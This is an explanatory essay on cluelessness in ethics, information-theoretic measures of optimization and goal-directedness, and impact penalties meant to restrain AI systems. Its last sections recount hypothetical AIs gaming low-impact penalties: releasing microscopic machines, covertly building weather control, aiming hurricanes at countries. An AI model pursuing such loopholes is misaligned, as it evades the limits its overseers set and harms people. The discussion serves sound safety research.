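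One response is to count fewer things as consequences. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), people often treat a coincidence or someone else's free choice as breaking a causal chain, but excluding consequences on this basis might abandon the spirit of consequentialism. If what matters is how well the world goes, it is hard to see why the meaning of "cause" should decide which deaths count.

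Another response, from the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, is that effects fade like ripples on a pond. The changes in who is born make this implausible. A third is that the good and bad effects cancel out, but Greaves shows that they usually don't. Suppose that an act has n unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and each as large as the benefit of the help. Their total is then a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of n:

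average size of the total ≈ 0.8 · √n

A million effects would typically add up to something 800 times as large as the original benefit. Helping the old lady would then have about a 50.04% chance of turning out better than not helping.

Cancellation does work for *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but not helping her might just as plausibly do so. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. In the example, the million unforeseen effects add an expected value of zero, so helping her keeps its original advantage.

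Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally probable when their evidence favors none of them. The principle can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know nothing about the books' colors. The chance that the book is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are red and nine other colors.

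Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but argues that some restricted version must be true. Doctors and statisticians use similar reasoning to interpret medical trials, and anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following their advice. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) expresses less confidence that the principle can be defended independently, but argues that all practical reasoning needs it, so the problem isn't peculiar to consequentialism.

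Greaves notes that critics of the principle of indifference often allow knowledge of how a system works to settle probabilities. Knowing that a system mixes is knowledge of this kind, so if the atmosphere mixes, there is a better argument than ignorance for the equal probabilities of a distant storm. Nobody has shown that human history mixes in the same way, so the argument about distant dictators still depends partly on the principle.

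The reply fails where an act has systematic effects that point in different directions. Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness and gives the example of a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetric, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. The bed nets are more like greenhouse gases than a wingbeat, because they may shift the probabilities themselves.

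*Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) defends consequentialism against such cases, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that this is enough to recommend them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The boundary between simple and complex cases is hard to draw. Helping an old lady, for example, might make bystanders a little more helpful, and that tendency has no matching opposite to cancel it.

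Greaves tentatively suggests that in complex cases people should use a set of probability estimates instead of one. Some estimates in the set might favor donating to the charity while others favor keeping the money. A lenient rule permits any act unless every estimate favors the same alternative, so it would allow both choices. A strict rule forbids an act if even one estimate favors an alternative, so it would forbid both.

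## What each measure of optimization says about a chaotic amplifier

Helping an old lady across the road changes the future enormously but doesn't steer it toward any particular outcome. Several writers have tried to measure steering, and many of them call their measure *optimization power*, a score for how improbable such a good result would have been without the thing that produced it. The three devices on the island are a good test of these scores because we know in advance that the steering device should score high and the stone and the paddle should score zero.

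### A coast of 1,024 cells

Suppose the coast forms a ring around the ocean, and we divide it into 1,024 cells of equal length. Left alone, the storm is equally likely to land in any of them. The empty bay is cell 7, and the steering device sends every storm there. The paddle, which starts weeks beforehand, moves the storm to a cell unrelated to the one it would have hit.

The paddle changes the storm's landing cell 99.9% of the time (1,023/1,024), leaving it the same only by coincidence. The average move is 256 cells, a quarter of the way around the ring. The figures are the same for the steering device, because a storm left alone would have hit cell 7 only once in 1,024 times and would have landed 256 cells away from it on average. The paired difference over many storms therefore can't be used to tell the two devices apart.

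The distribution difference can. A common way to calculate it is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ p_a(x) · log₂[ p_a(x) / p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the *default distribution*, the probability that the storm lands in cell x without the device, and p_a(x) is the probability with it. The sum covers every cell. For the paddle, the two probabilities are equal in every cell, so each logarithm is zero and the total is 0 bits. For the steering device, only cell 7 contributes to the sum, and its probability rises from 1/1,024 to 1. The total is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, one for each halving that reduces 1,024 cells to one.

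### Scoring a result against a ranking

A device that sent every storm into the fishing village would also have a divergence of 10 bits, because the formula contains no goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed a score that does contain one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and for an outcome x it is

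OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability by default. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such scores, MacDermott and Oldenziel give the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the default chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the score is 2 bits. They score an action by averaging over the outcomes it might lead to.

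If only cell 7 counts as success, the steering device gets 10 bits for every storm. The paddle gets 10 bits the one time in 1,024 that the storm hits cell 7. Otherwise it gets 0, because every possible outcome is at least as good as a miss. Its average is 10/1,024, or about 0.01 bits, which is negligible.

The result is worse for a full ranking, in which cell 7 comes first and every other cell has its own place below it. The steering device still scores 10 bits, but the paddle now averages about 1.44. Half of its storms land in the better half of the ranking and score at least 1 bit, a quarter land in the best quarter and score at least 2, and so on. Counting only whole bits gives an average of almost 1, and the fractions add the rest. The stone also averages 1.44 bits although it does nothing, so zero is the wrong baseline for Yudkowsky's score on a full ranking.

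Alex Altair, another researcher who writes about optimization, deals with this by defining *counterfactual optimization* as how far a system climbs the ranking over a period, in bits, minus the average climb from a range of starting states. For the storm, this gives the steering device 10 − 1.44 = 8.56 bits, while the paddle's average falls to 0. The starting states have to leave out the steering device, because if all of them included it, the average would also be 10 bits and the device would score 0.

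| Measure | Stone | Paddle | Steering device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the cell | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average distance moved | 0 cells | 256 cells | 256 cells |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Yudkowsky's score, only cell 7 counts | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |
| Yudkowsky's score, full ranking | 1.44 bits | 1.44 bits | 10 bits |
| Full ranking, minus the default average | 0 bits | 0 bits | 8.56 bits |

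The subtraction corrects the average score, but a single run in which the paddle happens to send a storm to cell 7 still scores 8.56 bits. Altair also suggests asking how much of the starting state one could change before the result stopped being good. In slightly different weather, the paddle's storm would land somewhere else, but the steering device would adjust its puffs and still bring its storm to the bay.

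### Choosing the target afterwards

Suppose the paddle's storm lands in cell 612, and someone then names cell 612 as the target. The default chance of hitting that cell was 1 in 1,024, so the paddle scores 10 bits, as much as the steering device. If the target is always named after the storm lands, both the paddle and the stone will score 10 bits every time.

Yudkowsky raises the same problem with a coin. If 30 tosses produce a random-looking string of heads and tails, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? His answer, taken from data compression, is that a claim about what something wants is useful only if it shortens the full description of events, including the claim itself. Naming cell 612 as the target takes 10 bits and saves 10 bits in describing where the storm landed, so the full description gets no shorter.

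Twenty storms are enough to distinguish the two devices. A list of twenty cells takes 200 bits. A rule such as "cell 7 every time" can replace the steering device's whole list, and it takes 10 bits for the cell plus a few more for the rule. The paddle's list almost certainly can't be shortened much by any rule. It is therefore legitimate to choose a target after the first storm, as long as later storms test it.

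A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that a high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance alone would do that well only about one time in a thousand. In the storm example, if cell 8 ranks second, a landing there scores 9 bits, but anyone who knows that the steering device never misses can conclude from that landing that the device was off. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the exact result was with an optimizer and without one.

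The problem extends beyond storms. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that one can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

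### How much better

Yudkowsky's score depends only on the order of the outcomes. MacDermott and Oldenziel wanted a score that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best.

The natural tool for measuring optimization is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. But its scale and zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, does not change which risks a person should take, so it should not change the optimization score either.

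MacDermott and Oldenziel tried subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then calculating what fraction of the default expected utility came from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. This solves the scaling problem, but adding a disaster with zero probability can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. The measure also fails in a simpler way for the storm. If the bay has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, all of the default expected utility comes from the bay. The fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the steering device scores 0 for a perfect result.

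They also examined John Wentworth's method of converting utilities into probabilities to express them in bits. They found that the extra bits one action achieves over another are the same quantity as its extra expected utility. Doubling the utilities therefore doubles the bits, which brings back the original problem. The two ended their review without finding a measure that satisfied them.

### A switch carries at most one bit

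Mutual information, the measure behind causal specificity, can also score how much an outcome reveals about the action that came before it. It can never exceed the uncertainty about the action itself:

I(A; X) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(number of possible actions)

Here A is the action, X is the outcome and H(A) is the *entropy* of the action, its uncertainty in bits. A switch with two positions therefore carries at most 1 bit, however large its effects. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and it also carries 1 bit.

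The paddle's on-off switch reaches this limit if the rest of the atmosphere is exactly fixed. "On" then leads to one particular cell and "off" almost certainly to another, so anyone who knows which cell goes with which position can infer the switch's position from the landing place. If the weather differs each time, the switch's position can't be inferred from the landing place at all, and the switch carries 0 bits.

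The steering device also has a switch. If it is on half the time, a landing anywhere except cell 7 proves that it was off, and a landing in cell 7 makes it almost certain that it was on. The landing place therefore gives 0.994 bits of information about the switch, which is about how much choice the person operating it has. Switching the device on changes the distribution of landing places by 10 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how narrow a target the device hits. To give the person 10 bits of choice, the device would need a dial with 1,024 settings, one for each cell.

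As in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, the result depends on how often each setting occurs. *Empowerment* removes this dependence by using whichever mix of actions gives the largest mutual information:

C = max I(A; X), over all possible mixes of actions

Empowerment is meant to measure the options an agent has. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would agree that it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can later sense.

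Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so it is a poor measure of optimization that has already happened. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the capacity of a physical system, which a particular controller may fail to use. A steering device with a dial that nobody touches still has 10 bits of empowerment. The paper also requires researchers to state how finely they distinguish outcomes, and to keep this fixed when they compare systems. If we divided the coast into 2,048 cells instead, a perfect dial would have 11 bits.

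Chaos can increase empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) showed that for small actions, empowerment depends on how sensitive a system's later states are to those actions. The paper connects empowerment to a version of the Lyapunov exponent that includes only the directions an agent can push in. The doubling map illustrates why chaos can have this effect. Suppose that an agent knows the starting number exactly and can raise it by any amount up to 2^-20, about a millionth, and that we read the result to the nearest 1,024th.

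| Step | Size of the region the agent can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About one cell | Between 0 and 1 bit |
| 15 | About 32 cells | About 5 bits |
| 20 | All 1,024 cells | 10 bits |

An agent that didn't know the starting number would have no empowerment by step 20, because every choice would leave all the cells equally likely. The same sensitivity gives an informed agent a wide choice and an uninformed one no choice at all. (How much an agent must know to steer a real chaotic system is a separate question.)

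An agent can be wrong about how much influence it has. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on describing agency in AI systems, distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment behaves, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes about the environment. Someone who trusts a worthless chart matching each of 1,024 paddle rhythms to a different landing place could have 10 bits of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment.

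### Influence that is no use

Real influence can be useless to the person who has it. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare empowerment with whether people can get what they want. They prove that an assistant trying to maximize a person's empowerment can prefer controls that affect a huge number of things the person doesn't care about over controls that would achieve every goal the person might have. They also prove that relabeling goals leaves mutual information unchanged, even if nobody ever achieves their goal as a result.

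Suppose someone connects the dial incorrectly, so that each setting sends the storm one cell too far. Anyone who trusts the labels will miss the intended cell every time. But we could still infer the setting exactly from where the storm lands, so the mutual information is still 10 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this with *individual power*, a measure that Heitzig had developed with a colleague named Potham:

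power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal g the person might have, and C(g) is the person's chance of achieving g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 in the original version, so a reliable way to achieve one goal counts for more than a small chance at each of many. The table uses ζ = 2 and treats each of the 1,024 cells as a possible goal, with different weather each time.

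| What the person controls | Mutual information between goal and landing place | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Dial with correct labels | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Dial that is one cell off | 10 bits | Minus infinity |
| Steering device stuck on cell 7 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Paddle | 0 bits | −10 bits |

Individual power puts all four in a sensible order. It separates the stuck device, which serves one possible goal perfectly, from the paddle, which gives every goal a 1 in 1,024 chance. But because it measures a person's options across many goals, a machine that pursued a single goal with great skill would score no more than 0 bits.

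The two failures don't require unusual cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed their simulations of random one-step environments to exclude both. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

### Changing the odds without aiming

The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't solve the puzzle, even though it gave the right answers for the stone, the paddle and the steering device. Suppose a volcanic eruption changes the winds, and every storm that season lands somewhere in the same stretch of 64 cells. The divergence is log₂(1,024/64), or 4 bits, although the volcano wasn't aiming at anything. If the winds happened to funnel every storm into one cell, the divergence would be 10 bits, the same as for the steering device.

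Divergence can also miss control that exists. Suppose the owner of the steering device draws a number from a hat before each storm and sets the dial to it. Every storm lands where the owner intended, but over many storms they hit each cell equally often, so the divergence is zero. To detect the control, we have to compare each storm's landing place with its target. The mutual information between the two is 10 bits.

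A distribution difference is therefore not enough to establish targeting, and anyone who ignores the individual targets can miss it altogether. What distinguishes the steering device from the volcano is how its behavior depends on its situation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use that dependence in a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

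MEG = max E[ log π(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here d is the choice the system makes, s is what it observes, and n is the number of options. The prediction π(d | s) gives the probability of each choice for a system that pursues the goal at a given level of competence but is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is over levels of competence. For a series of choices, the formula adds up the terms.

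One example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is equivalent to 1 bit. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

To apply this to the storm, suppose each device releases one puff, to the left or to the right. Depending on the weather, a left puff sends the storm to the bay half the time, and a right puff does the other half. The steering device always chooses the correct direction and scores 1 bit. The paddle always puffs left, so we can't predict its puff better than chance by assuming it is aiming for the bay, and it scores 0. The stone also scores 0 because it has only one option.

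The volcano is a harder case because it could get the maximum score. If it always erupts, and its eruptions always send storms to the same stretch of coast, it behaves exactly as we would expect of something that wanted storms to land there. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the general problem and suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate real goals from accidental ones. For example, in a season when an eruption would send storms the other way, the volcano would still erupt, while the steering device would change its puffs.

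The measure has other weaknesses. Something that always avoids the bay scores as highly as something that always hits it, although a minus sign could fix this. The score also depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. The paddle counts as perfectly goal-directed if the target is its own movements. If the researcher leaves the exact weather out of the model, neither puff appears to make the bay more likely, so the steering device scores 0.

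An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues also shows how looking for a goal after seeing the behavior can inflate the score. They used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal in the corner, and gave a simulated agent the best route. As they extended the goal from one square to four, the score for that goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence of deliberate effort. But when they used an algorithm to search for whichever goal best explained the agent's behavior, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the algorithm could select the narrower goal of reaching just those.

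Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue from cases like these that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one example, they replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so doing nothing is the best it can do, and one might conclude that it wants cheese. The 2024 measure avoids this conclusion because it gives zero to anything that cannot affect the goal. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we choose to model it. Measured against the default distribution, however, the outcome scores 0 bits if the mouse was certain to end up there anyway.

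Their objection about detail, that the same behavior can fit several goals, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior in one maze fits all three. Similarly, the steering device might be aiming for cell 7, for any empty bay, or for whatever cell is farthest from the village. We could find out which only by changing the coast.

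Researchers who study AI language models face both problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured a model's goal-directedness while accounting for its abilities, and found that the result differed from its task performance. This resembles the distinction between a mouse that can't find the cheese and one that isn't trying. The 2026 paper adds that inferring a system's goal from its behavior requires strong assumptions, such as that the system always does what is best for the goal. The paper therefore also looks for signs of goals inside the model.

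Examining a system's internals may not reveal whether it has a goal, either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers, but the program did no better than chance. The failure of one method on very simple networks doesn't show that goals are undetectable in larger ones.

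### What the observer knows

The paddle's score of 0 bits assumes that nobody knows which cell the storm will land in. Suppose an expert knows the position of nearly every particle in the atmosphere. Before each storm, the expert can predict with 99.9% confidence where it would land without the paddle. The other 1,023 cells share the remaining 0.1%, so each has a probability of about one in a million. The expert can also work out where the storm will land with the paddle running. To the expert, the paddle has made a one-in-a-million outcome certain, so the divergence is about 20 bits.

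The table compares the expert with an ordinary observer who knows only that all the cells are equally likely. The figures are averages over many storms.

| Measure | Paddle, ordinary observer | Paddle, expert | Steering device, ordinary observer | Steering device, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0 bits | 20 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Yudkowsky's score, only cell 7 counts | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
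| Yudkowsky's score, full ranking | 1.4 bits | 6 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |

The expert can't use the divergence to tell the paddle from the steering device. About half of the paddle's changes are improvements on the full ranking, and any improvement looks extremely improbable to someone who was sure of a worse result. An observer who knew everything would give a probability of exactly zero to every cell except the one it predicted, so the paddle's score on both measures would be infinite. A single target chosen in advance works much better, because the paddle hits cell 7 only once in 1,024 times, however surprising the expert finds a hit.

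In the comments on MacDermott and Oldenziel's review, a reader named Garrett objected that optimization shouldn't depend on anyone's knowledge. Garrett found it strange that learning how an agent works could make its behavior count as less optimized, and worried that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Garrett compared the approach to defining an atom as whatever makes the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predict well, which would be a poor start for a theory of atoms.

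Altair replied that the score measures surprise on the assumption that no optimizer is present, so learning about the optimizer doesn't lower the score. Altair also pointed out that a measure need not be a definition. For example, we can measure how long an object is without defining what an object is.

The storm example partly supports the first reply, because the expert gives the steering device a higher score than the ordinary observer does. But the expert also gives the paddle a high score, which raises Garrett's worry in a different form. Another commenter argued that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a theory of optimization should explain that difference instead of assuming it.

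The blog post *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the same difficulty with an asteroid and an entrepreneur. If optimizing means pushing the world into improbable states, an asteroid whose path astronomers have known for years seems to do no optimizing. But a good enough predictor would not have been surprised by Elon Musk's success with Tesla and SpaceX either. Commenters replied that the improbability is relative to a world without the asteroid or Musk, and that a predictor who foresees a result still needs someone to bring it about. This reply restores Musk's score, but it puts the asteroid in the same position as the volcano by giving it a score too, since the collision would not have happened without the asteroid.

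One proposal in the discussion of the review was to replace probability with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about it. For a long list of landing places, this measure separates the steering device from the paddle, as Yudkowsky's compression argument does. But the list would also have a very short description if a volcano funneled every storm into one cell, and it would have a long one if the owner drew targets from a hat.

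Yudkowsky accepted from the start that whether something counts as an optimizer depends on what the observer knows. According to the 2008 post, it makes sense to call something an optimizer when we can predict its result but not the steps it takes. A mind powerful enough to predict a person as we predict a machine would not need to mention the person's goals. The description fits the steering device, whose puffs look random but whose storms always reach the bay. The paddle is the reverse, because we can predict its movements but not where the storm will go.

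Abel and colleagues extend the point from optimization to agency in general. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer must make, including where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar view by a different argument, that calling something an agent in physics means leaving out its physical causes. On this view, the wind compressing a gas could be described as an agent as easily as a person pushing a piston.

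*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a feature of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It looks for agency in how a system handles information from outside, and requires at least that the system can take some in. The paddle has no instruments, so it fails this requirement no matter who is watching. The requirement is only a minimum, though, because a paddle that sped up in warm weather would meet it without steering anything.

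*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) argues that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be scientifically respectable, as long as researchers state the frame. Energy depends on the frame in which it is measured, and information depends on what the observer already knew. The comparison is fair, but physics has exact rules for converting an energy from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet precisely defined a frame for agency, and that it is unclear how to choose one.

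For the storm, we can replace the observer's beliefs with an experiment. We could record many storms with a device running and many without it, and use the frequencies as the two distributions. The score would then depend on what we keep the same between runs. If we could restart the atmosphere in the same state every time, the paddle would always move the storm from cell 612 to the same other cell, and its score would be infinite, as it was for the observer who knew everything. The score is 0 if the weather varies between runs.

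The second experiment is the right one for measuring aim, regardless of how much anyone knows, because something that aims for the bay gets storms there from many different starting points. A test that uses only one starting point can't detect aim.

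## What happened when impact was written down as a penalty for AI systems

Some researchers have tried to restrain AI systems by penalizing their influence. They worry that a powerful system told to make paperclips might take over factories all over the world to make more of them. They propose subtracting from the system's score an *impact measure*, a number for how much it changes the world, so that it makes a few thousand paperclips and stops. The designer then has to define a small change, which is hard because even switching on a computer changes next month's storms.

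### Armstrong's two readings

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested several definitions in an online post. In the post's example, the AI's program has to pass along a wire, and a chance event occasionally erases it on the way. The designers can then compare the worlds where the program gets through with the worlds where it doesn't. No exact world belongs to both groups, because only one group contains a running AI. Armstrong therefore sorted worlds into categories using a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through each city. The impact is the total difference in the categories' probabilities:

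impact = Σ |P(W | AI runs) − P(W | AI erased)|

Here W is a category of worlds with very similar measurements.

Armstrong pointed out two ways to read this formula. One is to estimate each probability separately and then subtract. The other is to estimate the size of the difference directly. Chaos ruins the second reading, because someone who suspects that the AI will change where a hurricane forms knows that the difference is large, even without knowing where the hurricane will go.

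We can calculate both for the coast of 1,024 cells. Suppose the AI's cooling fans disturb the air as the paddle did. For one exact state of the atmosphere, let p₁(W) and p₀(W) be the probabilities that the storm lands in cell W with and without the fans. Each is either 0 or 1. E is the average over all the states the atmosphere might be in.

| Reading | Formula | Result for the fans |
|---|---|---|
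| Estimate each probability, then subtract | Σ \|E[p₁(W)] − E[p₀(W)]\| | 0 |
| Estimate the difference directly | E[ Σ \|p₁(W) − p₀(W)\| ] | 1.998 |

The first reading gives a distribution difference. Every cell has a probability of 1/1,024 with or without the fans, so the difference is 0. The second reading gives a paired difference, which compares where the storm lands with the fans and where it lands without them. These are almost always different cells. When they differ, each of the two cells adds 1 to the total, giving 2, the largest total possible.

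### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that such a penalty would make an AI more dangerous. The AI might release vast numbers of microscopic machines to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back to the course it would otherwise have taken. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI could always do nothing, so if its task is worth at most 1 point, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. A plan involving microscopic machines everywhere could easily have a higher one.

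Yudkowsky answered that physics is not stable enough for this to work. Even a different pattern of activity in the AI's transistors would have effects that grow as they spread, so everything except the exact "do nothing" action would carry a huge penalty. In his example, an AI answers a question, and the answer makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

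Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that so many random influences affect the weather that one sneeze doesn't change the probability of a hurricane. Christiano compared a hurricane to the combined result of a million yes-or-no events, where changing any one reverses the result, as with the lamp and its hundred switches. If an observer has a probability p of being wrong about each of n other switches, flipping one switch changes the observer's probability that the lamp is on by

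(1 − 2p)^n

If an observer is 99% sure of each switch and there are ten other switches, the change is 82 percentage points, so the observer can still predict the effect fairly well. The change falls to 13 points with a hundred others, and to less than two parts in a billion with a thousand.

Another commenter insisted that the sneeze could decide whether the hurricane happened. That is correct, but it concerns the paired difference, whereas Christiano was defending a penalty based on the AI's probabilities. The commenter's stronger objection was that some effects are both large and predictable, such as when an answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new energy technology. Yudkowsky agreed and gave a more personal example, in which the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them. Christiano's argument doesn't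 apply to these cases because the AI can foresee the effect.

Christiano also described a way to avoid most of the problem by measuring impact for only an hour. The AI would run in an insulated box, and its operators would destroy everything in the box except the answer before the hour was up. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from telling the AI to care about nothing beyond the next hour. Christiano replied that he meant the example only to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle.

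### A penalty at its maximum

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, considers a definition that does compare exact outcomes. The penalty for a plan is the average distance between what would happen under the plan and what would happen if the AI did nothing:

penalty = E[ distance(outcome of the plan, outcome of doing nothing) ]

This formula measures the distance first and averages afterwards, as in Armstrong's second reading. If distance means how far the atoms have moved, then under any plan except doing nothing, practically every molecule of air will be somewhere else a month later. All of these plans therefore get about the maximum penalty, so the penalty can't influence which of them the AI chooses. Since the AI will rearrange the hurricanes anyway, sending one to a target adds nothing to its penalty.

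The fault might not appear in testing. According to Arbital, an early version of the AI might have a simple model of the world in which most acts leave most things alone, so the penalty would seem to work. A more capable version would calculate that every act changes all the weather, and the penalty would no longer help distinguish between plans.

An AI that has to act repeatedly could reduce its later penalties by making the weather less chaotic. In Arbital's example, an AI tasked with painting every car pink uses paint containing tiny machines that quietly build a weather-control system. Building the system disturbs the weather as much as any other action would, but the AI's later actions will no longer disturb it.

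### An ice age and aimed hurricanes

Daniel Filan, then a graduate student working on AI safety, turned Arbital's argument into two test cases in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*. In both, an AI has to cool a data center. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or do something drastic that would work better. In "Chaotic Weather" the drastic option is to start an ice age. In "Chaotic Hurricanes" it is to direct hurricanes at industrial countries, without increasing the total number of hurricanes, so that those countries emit less greenhouse gas. A good impact measure should lead the AI to choose normal cooling in both cases.

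To see why a maxed-out penalty fails, we can use the objective that Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the impact, and μ sets how much the impact matters. Suppose R is the average number of cells by which the AI moves each storm around the coast, and the task scores are as follows.

| Action | u | R | U if μ = 0.001 | U if μ = 0.01 |
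|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 1 | 256 | 0.744 | −1.56 |
| Aim the hurricanes | 1.2 | 256 | 0.944 | −1.36 |

The AI aims the hurricanes if the penalty is light and does nothing if it is heavy. No value of the penalty weight μ makes normal cooling the best choice, because aiming the hurricanes incurs the same penalty and scores higher on the task.

Filan suggests that an impact measure could pass the ice age test by ignoring individual molecules and using their average motion in each region. Normal cooling hardly changes those averages, but an ice age changes them a lot. The hurricane case is harder because some averages stay the same. Suppose ten hurricanes a year are normally spread evenly over 100 stretches of coast, and ten of those stretches are industrial. The expected number is 0.1 a year for each stretch. If the AI sends one hurricane to each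 industrial stretch, the expected number rises to 1 there and falls to 0 in the others, but the total is still ten.

| What the measure compares | Normal cooling | Ice age | Aimed hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions of air molecules | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |
| Average temperature and yearly number of hurricanes | Low | High | Low |
| Average temperature and expected hurricanes on each stretch of coast | Low | High | High |

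Only the last definition passes both tests. It uses a coarse description that still keeps the details that matter to people, and it compares expected values instead of exact runs.

Even this definition can fail if it relies on the AI's own predictions. To aim a hurricane, an AI would need to know a great deal about how small disturbances affect the weather. It might then also know which hurricanes its ordinary cooling fans would move, so normal cooling would change the expected numbers too. Armstrong and Levinstein note that their approach is easier if the AI can't predict chaotic events well, because its accidental effects then count for less than its deliberate ones.

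### Counting only foreseeable effects

An obvious fix is to penalize an AI only for effects that someone could foresee. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, recommends something similar. It gives the example of lifting a finger, which eventually changes who is born, but people don't usually call that a side effect.

Arbital raises the concern that the repair confuses what happens with what someone knows about it, which might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. That depends on what the measure includes. Suppose the poison will kill ten people chosen at random from a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in 100,000, so a measure based only on large changes in any one person's chances would miss it. But the expected number of deaths rises by ten, so a measure that includes this number would detect the harm even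 if the AI didn't know who the victims would be. A wingbeat changes who dies in storms, but it doesn't change how many deaths we should expect.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas shows how easily a measure can miss a change of this kind. They group worlds using millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The example formula takes the largest change in the probability of any single combination of results:

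R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

Here V is one complete set of measurements. Suppose an AI sends every storm to the inhabited half of our coast. The probability of each inhabited cell rises from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024. Because R is only the largest change, it is less than 0.001, although every storm now hits people. With billions of measurements, any one combination is far less probable. Adding up the sizes of all the changes instead gives 1, out of a maximum of 2. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work.

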